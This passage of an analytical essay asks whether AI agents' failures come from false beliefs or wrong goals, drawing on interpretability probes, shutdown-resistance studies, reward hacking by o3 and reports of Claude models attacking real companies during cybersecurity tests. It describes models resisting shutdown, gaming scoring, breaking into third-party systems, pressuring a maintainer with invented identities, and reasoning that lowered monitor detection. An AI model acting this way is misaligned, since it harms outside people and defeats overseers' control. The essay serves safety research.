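The experiments count against the simplest perceptual explanation of the original failure, since the channels track cheese far outside the region where it appeared in training. But they don't settle whether the failure came from perception or goals. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was further away in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. Its goal may give less weight to distant cheese, or the signal may fade before it reaches the later layers. One could find out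 by comparing the channels in mazes where the agent went for the cheese and mazes where it ignored the cheese, then strengthening the signal in the second group.

### Reading plans and maps

More recently, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game. The researchers used linear probes to predict, from the agent's internal activations, whether and from which direction it would next step onto each square, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the raw board. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers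 held the agent still for five steps to give it time to compute.

The researchers then steered the agent with the probes' weights. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the vector for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Adding these vectors at the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels with two possible routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

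The steered agent still got the boxes onto their targets, so the edit changed its plan but not its final goal. Plans are of limited use for diagnosis because they depend on both beliefs and goals. An agent may plan never to step on a square because it believes the way is blocked or because it doesn't want to go there, and the plan alone doesn't show which. If the plan already leads past the coin, we can at least rule out an error in executing it.

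Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, address more directly whether an agent's failures come from its beliefs or its goals. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a goal square, with the whole maze written out in its prompt. They used a probe to decode the model's internal map of the maze, then checked whether each move was good on the true map and on the decoded one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were bad on the true map were good on the decoded map. The team concludes that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

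This is the right comparison, but the figure probably overstates how many failures were perceptual. There are only four moves, and in an open grid two of them are often equally good, so many bad moves would look good on an inaccurate map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where chance agreement should be rarer, the share fell to 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the true map better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which is hard to explain if the model acts on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoding lost information by assigning the agent and the goal one position each when the model's own representation was blurred.

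The probe also read the maps from activations recorded before the model reasoned about its move. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, so the model may have based its move on a different map. Patching didn't settle whether it had. Patching changed the model's moves only when the team patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at positions like those where the probe had read the map had no effect.

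The same model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs through mazes that had no door. The team suspects that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, which would make this a stray goal. But the model may instead have expected a door, and a probe for doors could help to tell which explanation is right.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe can succeed without having found anything that works as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for language models, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

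- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the readings are consistent with each other. A model that registers "Paris is in France" as true should register "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the reading.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
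- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way that one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

The first three conditions guard against mislabelled probes. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

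Before trusting a probe, researchers must show that it correctly reads the agent's true beliefs in familiar situations, but they need it to detect a false belief in an unfamiliar one. The probe is also a trained model and may fail off-distribution. If it outputs "simulated" while the agent attacks a real system, the agent may wrongly believe the system is simulated, or the probe may be misreading the agent's belief.

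An intervention can help test for use. If changing the reading to "real" stops the attack, the agent was probably using the state as a belief. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what a model does with a belief depends on its goal. True beliefs help both a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive, though the two will say different things. When the experimenter writes "real" into Agent C, it continues to attack, exactly as it would if the state played no part in its decisions. Testing for use is therefore nearly circular as a diagnosis, because it requires knowing the goal that the test was supposed to reveal.

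Experimenters can test whether an agent uses a representation by giving it a task where its goal isn't in doubt. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a prompt describes rain, a reader who doesn't want to get wet, and a choice between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If pushing the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, it uses that state as a belief. An experimenter could likewise ask an agent which of several systems hold real customer data, and check that editing the "real" state changes the answer. If the same edit makes no difference to the attack, a wrong goal becomes more likely, though the agent may still use the information when answering but not when attacking.

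### Why goals are harder to read

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a network is not enough, and aims to find propositional attitudes. Each of these combines a proposition with a stance towards it, such as belief or desire. A system may represent a war because it believes one has started, because it has the goal of starting one, or because it is supposing one to work out what would follow. An active feature for "real system" is just as ambiguous, since it might be active while the agent considers what it would do if the system were real.

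Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge, in which a program lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess player, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain move wins, and then the goal of making that move. If the log were complete, one could tell a perceptual error from a wrong goal by reading it.

Current methods fall well short of this, and they do worse with goals than with beliefs. Training a probe requires labelled examples. For a belief-like state, researchers can get the labels by recording facts about the world, for example where the pieces are on a board. They have no equivalent record of what the agent wants. Labelling examples by what the agent was rewarded for assumes that training produced the intended goal, and labelling them by what the agent did relies on behavioural evidence again.

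Chalmers distinguishes two sources of evidence about what a state represents. *Information*, which probes rely on, concerns what causes the state. *Use*, which interventions rely on, concerns what the state causes. Goals depend mostly on use, because a desire for the coin needn't correlate with anything in the present scene, so the evidence for a goal is likely to be indirect. For example, if an experimenter edits the coin's apparent position and the agent follows it everywhere, the agent probably wants the coin, even if nobody has found a state that represents wanting it.

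### The trouble with calling something a coin detector

All of these experiments attach labels to internal states, and choosing a label can involve assuming the answer. *Understanding RL Vision* calls a feature a "coin" feature because a person looked at image patches that activated it and saw coins. Other hand-written labels in the paper include "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "agent or enemy moving right", so the disjunction problem appears in the labels themselves.

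Probes have the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains one probe to detect coins in ordinary CoinRun levels and another to detect the end wall.

| What is in view | Correct label for "coin" | Correct label for "end wall" | Found in ordinary levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no | yes |
| Coin alone | yes | no | no |
| End wall alone | no | yes | no |

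The two researchers' labels match on every image from the levels they use, so the same training gives them the same probe. Only their choice of name makes it a coin probe or a wall probe. If it fails to respond to a moved coin, the first researcher will report that the agent is blind to the coin, and the second that the agent correctly registers the absence of the wall. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues about agents trained to answer questions relies on the same ambiguity.

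Researchers can address this by training and testing the probe on levels that include the last two rows. The labels then differ, so they can find out which one the state follows. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, which let them tell that their channels tracked it and not the corner. When Koch's team looked for features in levels with moved coins, the result was much less clear. Several features responded to coins, but some of them also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to pick out coins in every context. The network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only change from training.

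Separating the coin from the wall is worth doing, but a probe trained on the new levels may learn to find coins in information that the agent carries but never uses. This risk is greater with more powerful probes. Arghal's team decoded about 76% of cells correctly in 11-by-11 grids with a small neural network and 39% with a linear probe, but some of the difference may come from the neural network probe's own computation. Editing the agent's internal state reduces this worry, provided that the edit changes the agent's behaviour.

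The agent may also have no separate state for coins. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world, but acknowledge that this may not be true of real agents. An agent that never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level may represent only a mixture of the two, in which case the experimenter has no "coin" value to correct.

Even a perfect separation shows only what triggers a state, not which responses are mistakes. A state that responds to both coins and end walls could mean either "coin" or "coin or end wall". To choose between these readings, the investigator needs a theory of content or other internal states that respond differently to coins and walls, such as one that registers a failure when the agent reaches a wall and finds no coin.

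## Correcting the beliefs of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads its instructions and the results of its actions as text, so an experimenter can try to correct one of its beliefs by writing the truth into that text. This is far easier than finding and editing the activations that encode the belief, and it works on models whose internals nobody understands. But the agent may not believe what it reads. If it keeps misbehaving after a correction, it may have a wrong goal, or it may have found the correction unconvincing.

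### False beliefs about the instructions

An agent can be mistaken about what people want from it as well as about its surroundings. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether such a mistake explained why some language models resisted shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt didn't mention allowing a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown.

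Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, proposed that o3 and the other models resisted shutdown because they had misunderstood their instructions, rather than because they had a goal of preserving themselves. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

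Palisade replied that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more models and varied how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Clearer wording generally reduced interference, but some models still interfered despite explicit instructions, in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain why models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

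Both sides may be right, since a misunderstanding could explain o3's behaviour without explaining every other model's. But even for o3, the clarified prompt gives a new instruction as well as correcting a belief. A model might understand that the researchers wanted it to allow the shutdown, but care more about finishing the problems unless somebody explicitly ranked the two. It would resist under the old prompt and comply under the new one, just like a model that had misread the old prompt.

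One way to tell a misunderstanding from a wrong goal is to ask the model what it thinks the user wanted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports doing this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), after finding that o3 sometimes exploited flaws in how a task was scored instead of doing the task. When asked whether this was what the user had intended, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. This shows that o3 could tell what the user wanted, which counts against a misunderstanding. It doesn't quite rule one out, because the question came afterward and drew attention to something o3 may not have considered while it was working.

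### Attacks on real systems

In several incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which each model had to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave the model access to the real internet.

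Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated company's systems.

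In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to false beliefs. The models had been trying to complete their exercises and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But some facts in the same account fitted this explanation badly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

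Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised this diagnosis. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to Claude's biased reading of the evidence and its recklessness. It also disclosed an earlier incident, in which a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system after trying to abandon its exercise. A fault in the testing software kept the exercise running, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

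### Rerunning a transcript with different evidence

Much of the evidence for the new diagnosis came from resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a recorded transcript. Anthropic's researchers used it roughly as follows:

1. Pick a point shortly before the model did something harmful.
2. Edit what the model has just read, for instance to make the target look more real or more obviously simulated.
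3. Let the model continue many times. If it continues for more than one turn, another model makes up the results of its actions, so nothing real comes to harm.
4. Compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the edit.

Researchers can rerun a language model from the moment before a decision, which is a considerable advantage over experiments on humans. The main weakness is that everything before the edit stays in the transcript, including the model's earlier misconduct and its stated reasons. The model may continue to misbehave partly because the transcript shows it already doing so.

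The three models responded quite differently.

| Model | What the researchers counted | No edit | Hints about whether the target was real | Explicit correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Out-of-bounds actions | about 45% | about 45% when it looked more real | 0% by the original route, after a line saying the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Standing down within 10 actions | 5.5% | 0% when it looked fake | 100% when the model's reasoning began by asserting that the target was real |
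| Opus 4.7 | Acting on the real company's system | about 69% | about 67% when it looked more real | about 23% after a notice forbidding access, 0% after a note from the operator |

### Mythos 5: hints and certainty

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, adding details typical of a real system to what it had just read. The share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. In one rerun, it said it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Hints also made no clear difference to its actions earlier, when it was still only exploring.

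This looks like Agent C, which attacks whether or not the target is real, but Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan when the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of reruns, it searched for a simulated place to publish the software instead, which Agent C would have had no reason to do. Mythos 5 apparently distinguished between harming real systems and simulated ones, so its goal was not simply to attack whatever it could reach.

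That leaves agents A and B, which also stop when they are certain. A thinks harm is unlikely but gives it a lot of weight, while B gives it little weight. The hints resembled the test in which an experimenter raises the agent's probability for "real" in steps, but nobody knows how far they raised it. "The target might be real" could express a probability of 5% or 60%. Answers to a follow-up question suggest that the probability often stayed low. Across both points in the transcript, Mythos 5 said that its actions would or might affect real people or systems in 10% of reruns without the hints and 17% with them, and the error bars overlapped. So the hints may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed.

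The model's own estimates allow a rough calculation. An agent with probability p for "real" attacks only if the loss from attacking a real system is less than (1 − p) / p times the gain from attacking a simulated one. When the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 soon after it had chosen its plan, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, going ahead makes sense only if harming strangers' computers is less than 19 times as bad as solving the exercise is good. (Asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, which raises the limit to between 49 and 99.)

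The designers are unlikely to have intended a limit as low as 19, so these numbers make Mythos 5 look more like B than A. They are only suggestive, because the model was still preparing to publish at that point and said it would stop if it met signs of a real identity check. The probability a model gives on request may also have little to do with what guides its actions.

### The internal research model: a lucky stop

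In the original incident, the internal research model stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when the researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

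The model did respond to evidence, since it never stood down when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one or otherwise made the target look fake. They also wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model stood down in every rerun that began with a statement that the target was real, and in none that began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

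This is perhaps the closest thing in these experiments to overwriting a belief. The model can explain away a line in a log file, but here the correction appears as its own conclusion. By the correction test, the model had made a perceptual error. However, some of the effect may have come from the interruption itself, since a neutral opening sentence also raised the rate of standing down, to 14%. Language models also tend to continue text consistently, so a statement that the target is real may lead to one about stopping without changing anything that deserves to be called a belief.

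Another experiment changed the model's options instead of its evidence. The researchers told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had broken. When they reran it from the point where its target disappeared, it always quit within four turns. When they reran it from the point where it was wondering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of reruns. A model that wanted to attack real companies would have had little reason to quit. The model seems to have been strongly inclined to continue the exercise as long as it had no approved way to stop. Consistent with this, when the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

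### Opus 4.7: a mistake about permission

Hints that the target was real could have done little to correct Opus 4.7, because it already recognized this. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real operating company and 75% of the time that it had authorization. It usually assumed that the company had an arrangement with the exercise's organizers, since the system was reachable from the exercise's network and had the right name.

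The researchers first inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years, which made almost no difference. They then added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted. The rate of acting on the target fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were reading pages or data. Attempts to change data, get past a login or scan the system fell from 20.8% to 2.1%. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the model left the system alone in every rerun.

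So Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on a false belief about permission, which makes it the best candidate of the three for a perceptual error. However, a notice that forbids access is an order as well as information, as the clarified shutdown prompt was. An agent that didn't care about the company but always obeyed explicit prohibitions would have responded in the same way.

The agent's belief was also weak. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none, though they had told it nothing new. It could have corrected the mistake itself if it had thought to check, but in the reruns it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

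The researchers also asked Opus 4.7 to divide its probability among three explanations. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company that had nothing to do with it. With a 25% chance of harming an unrelated company, attacking makes sense only if that harm is less than three times as bad as the exercise is valuable. On these figures, Opus 4.7 was reckless even by its own estimate. But these are averages, and the model may have been almost certain it had permission in some reruns and doubtful in others.

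### What agents say and what they do

AISI also had an incident in July 2026, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. Agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. In its notes, Mythos 5 called the real people involved "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

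Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated this run for AISI in a simulated environment. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, from which the agent continues. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then applied up to 16 further edits. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had treated as signs of a simulation. Others stated that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets, or that an attack would affect real people.

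At each level of editing, the team let some copies of the model continue the task for up to 50 turns and asked other copies whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and with all 16 edits in place it continued the attack in every run. When the team then added a section with instructions not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

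Other models showed a similar gap. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

These models may, like Agent B, know about the harm but give it too little weight. Or they may be able to work out that the attack is harmful but not do so while they are busy with the task. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Similarly, the rats with an aversion to a food avoided the tray it came in but kept pressing the lever for it.

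When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might do real harm, Anthropic's researchers followed up by asking why it was continuing. It stopped or cut back in only 7% of these cases, and in more than half it withdrew the admission. This is some evidence that inattention wasn't the whole problem, at least for Mythos 5 in that incident, because a merely inattentive model should have stopped the attack once the issue was raised.

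The gap may also come partly from the questions. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, a clear gap remained only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic likewise found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one about whether the model was connected to the real internet. A pointed question may lead a model to take seriously a possibility it had never considered, such as that the maintainer is a real person. Its answer is then weak evidence of what it believed before the question.

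### Why explicit corrections had different effects

Anthropic used one line to stop Mythos 5's original plan in every rerun, whereas AISI's 16 edits had no visible effect and its explicit prohibition sometimes failed. The corrections differed in where they appeared and how long they had to last, so these results may not conflict.

Anthropic measured how quickly a correction wears off by inserting a user message at different distances before a harmful action. The message reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in the task.

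| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. Three turns of the model's own activity were enough to outweigh the reminder, even though it was still available in the transcript.

This doesn't fit either of our two explanations very well. If Mythos 5 had falsely believed that other systems were in scope, a correction should have lasted. If it had a firm goal of attacking them, the reminder should have failed from the start. The behavior is more like a habit that a reminder can interrupt but not easily break. The result of a correction can therefore depend on when one checks. Immediately after the reminder, Mythos 5 seems to have made a correctable mistake, but three turns later it usually carries on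 as if nobody had corrected it.

Much of the difference between the two teams' results is probably due to corrections fading over time. Anthropic put its decisive line in the last text Mythos 5 read before acting, whereas AISI put its edits in a long summary and then gave the model up to 50 turns, so its corrections had far more time to fade.

The model was also at an earlier stage in Anthropic's reruns. It was about to commit to a plan, whereas in AISI's reruns it had already spent a long time on the attack. AISI's summary still described the attack and listed possible next steps, so the prohibition contradicted the text around it. Mythos 5 commented on this contradiction in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that instructions about scope would normally come from the system prompt or the user. A model may reasonably give less authority to a line in its own notes.

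The teams also counted different things. AISI counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. Anthropic's figure of 0% covers only the original route and leaves out the 22% of reruns in which Mythos 5 looked for a simulated alternative.

Finally, AISI's result for the prohibition is imprecise. With 3 failures in 25 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 31%, and a rate near the bottom of that range would be close to Anthropic's zero. The result for the 16 edits is much harder to attribute to chance. Moving Anthropic's line several turns back, or repeating AISI's prohibition before every action, could show how much placement matters.

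### When "this is simulated" is true

For safety reasons, researchers have to replicate these incidents in simulations. This makes the agent's belief that the systems and people are simulated true, though it was false in the original incident.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model in it 150 times from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had described its situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually described the whole environment as simulated, but in about a quarter of its harmful runs it thought the computers were real and the people were bots or actors.

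An agent with exactly the intended goal might also attack a system that it correctly believed to be simulated. These runs therefore don't show whether the agent carefully recognized the simulation or recklessly assumed whatever suited it. That depends on how good its reasons were, and Anthropic acknowledges that the simulation may have been recognizable, for example from messages from "humans" that read as if a language model had written them.

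The same problem affects AISI's edits. When the summary told Mythos 5 that it was on the live public internet, the statement was false, though it had been true in the original incident. A very perceptive agent would have rightly disbelieved the correction. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this explains their results, because only 9% of runs contained reasoning about whether the results of Mythos 5's actions were simulated. That is fairly reassuring, as long as the written reasoning reveals most of what the model suspected. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. Anthropic's reruns of the original transcripts, particularly the single-turn ones, are less exposed to this problem because the model was continuing from the record of a run with real internet access.

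A model that thinks its environment is simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, but a model that thinks researchers are checking whether it behaves well may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

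Anthropic's models may be improving rapidly, but the team can't tell how much of the decline comes from better goals and how much from better detection of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer Claude models mostly explained holding back by saying that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. So Mythos 5 often held back because it didn't expect to succeed, which isn't evidence of a good goal.

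Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models also say this when it isn't true, as Mythos 5 did in July, and OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The recommendation is a sensible precaution, because an agent that attacks whenever it believes a system is simulated is dangerous if it forms that belief too easily. But it doesn't settle whether the agent's belief or its goal was at fault in a particular run.

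## When the goal distorts the belief

The correction test assumes that an experimenter can replace an agent's belief without changing its goal. The result is harder to interpret if the goal helped produce the belief. For example, an agent that wants to finish an exercise may conclude that its target is simulated because that conclusion lets it continue. *Model Incrimination* (2026), which develops methods for determining whether a model's bad behaviour comes from malign intent, gives confusion as an example of a benign cause. If an agent is confused because the confusion serves its goal, neither malign intent nor benign confusion describes it well.

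### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

Psychologists call reasoning "motivated" when it is biased towards a conclusion the person prefers. In these incidents, the preferred conclusion would be the one that lets the agent carry on.

In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Ziva Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot weren't sceptical, which counts against the explanation that heavy consumers doubted the article because they knew more about caffeine.

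Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion they wanted if they can't. What they want to believe affects which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply, usually without their noticing. The need for a persuasive case might explain why Mythos 5 carried on when it saw hints that its target was real but dropped its original plan after a plain statement that the target was real.

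Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions less likely to be flagged by a monitor, a second model that reads transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the run in which Mythos 5 published harmful software, it flagged about 1% of actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with three other conditions, because in all four an agent may attack a real system while calling it simulated.

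| Condition | What the agent believes | Why it says "simulated" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The system is simulated | The evidence misled it |
| Lying | The system is real | It wants others to believe otherwise |
| Wilful blindness | The system may well be real | It has avoided finding out |
| Motivated reasoning | The system is simulated | It has read the evidence in favour of carrying on |

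The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Mythos 5's behavior fits this definition only in part. It never systematically tested whether its internet access was real, and Anthropic found five places where it responded to signs of realism by noting that its next step would work either way. But none of these occurred while it was considering a harmful action, and when asked, it put the chance that its target was real at only 5%. The internal research model's behavior doesn't fit, because it spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) considering whether the internet was real, though it still got the answer wrong.

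### Davidson and Mele on self-deception

Philosophers disagree about whether people who deceive themselves must intend to. Donald Davidson thought that self-deception involves something close to an intention. In his example, a man has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to think he will fail again. This thought is painful, so he makes himself believe he will pass, perhaps by focusing on the encouraging evidence. He also still believes he will fail, since that belief is what motivates him to keep believing he will pass. Davidson concluded that the mind must be partly divided, with a boundary that keeps the two beliefs apart.

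Alfred Mele finds this picture unnecessary in ordinary cases. It is hard to see how somebody could believe both that he will pass and that he won't, or how a plan to fool himself could work if he knew about it. Mele proposes conditions that require neither. A person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if

1. the belief is false,
2. the person treats the relevant evidence in a way that is biased by what he or she wants,
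3. this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and
4. the person's evidence at the time favours the opposite belief.

For instance, a man who wants a classmate to love him may think she is playing hard to get when she refuses to go out with him. He isn't trying to mislead himself, and he doesn't secretly know that she isn't interested.

The disagreement affects what investigators should look for. On Davidson's account, the agent should hold a true belief somewhere, or at least recognize that the evidence points the other way. Mele requires only that the agent treat the evidence in a biased way, so an agent could have deceived itself even if a search for hidden knowledge finds none. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, which fits Mele's account more easily. Mythos 5 meets the first condition, and probably the fourth.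 It already held the belief when it reached the real internet, but biased treatment of evidence can sustain a belief as well as start one. The second condition, that the bias comes from what the agent wants, is the difficult one.

### The same evidence out of context

To measure the bias, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

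So Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the researchers asked the copies about every result, whereas the figures for the run count only what the model happened to write. The copies also hadn't read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. A fairer control would give the copies the original prompt along with each result, but none of Mythos 5's earlier reasoning.

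Even an agent that trusted the prompt enough to start at odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "simulated" would reach about even odds after ten realistic results, if each were twice as likely in a real system. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. However, this calculation treats the results as independent, and a full replica of the internet would explain all of them at once, as the internal research model concluded. Anyone running one exercise would be very unlikely to build a replica on that scale, so an unbiased reasoner should have been reluctant to assume one.

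The internal research model had better grounds for uncertainty. A well-known public storage site was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of what it saw while considering the question was evidence that the internet was real. The model itself classed 31% as evidence of a real internet, 38% as evidence of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of replays, so its original conclusion wasn't a fluke.

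Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. The rate fell to about 15% within roughly the next 180 actions and was close to zero when it published. It then jumped to about 40% when software condensed the transcript into a summary for the second time. The fall is hard to justify from the evidence, which increasingly indicated that the model was on the real internet. The jump suggests that the denials depended partly on the text that had built up in the transcript.

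### Errors that all favour one answer

Järviniemi and colleagues looked at the quality of the arguments instead. They asked models whether the maintainer of the open-source project was a real person, and compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification from the answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

The most common argument, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. For example, Mythos 5 reasoned that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a legitimate exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. In a few answers, it treated independent sources agreeing about dates as a sign of a good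 simulation, although such consistency is evidence against a simulation.

The one-sidedness is less striking than it sounds, because the team knew that the maintainer was real and might not have noticed a weak argument for the true answer. A model that has already answered "simulated" will also mostly argue for that answer. The comparison between models is more informative. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

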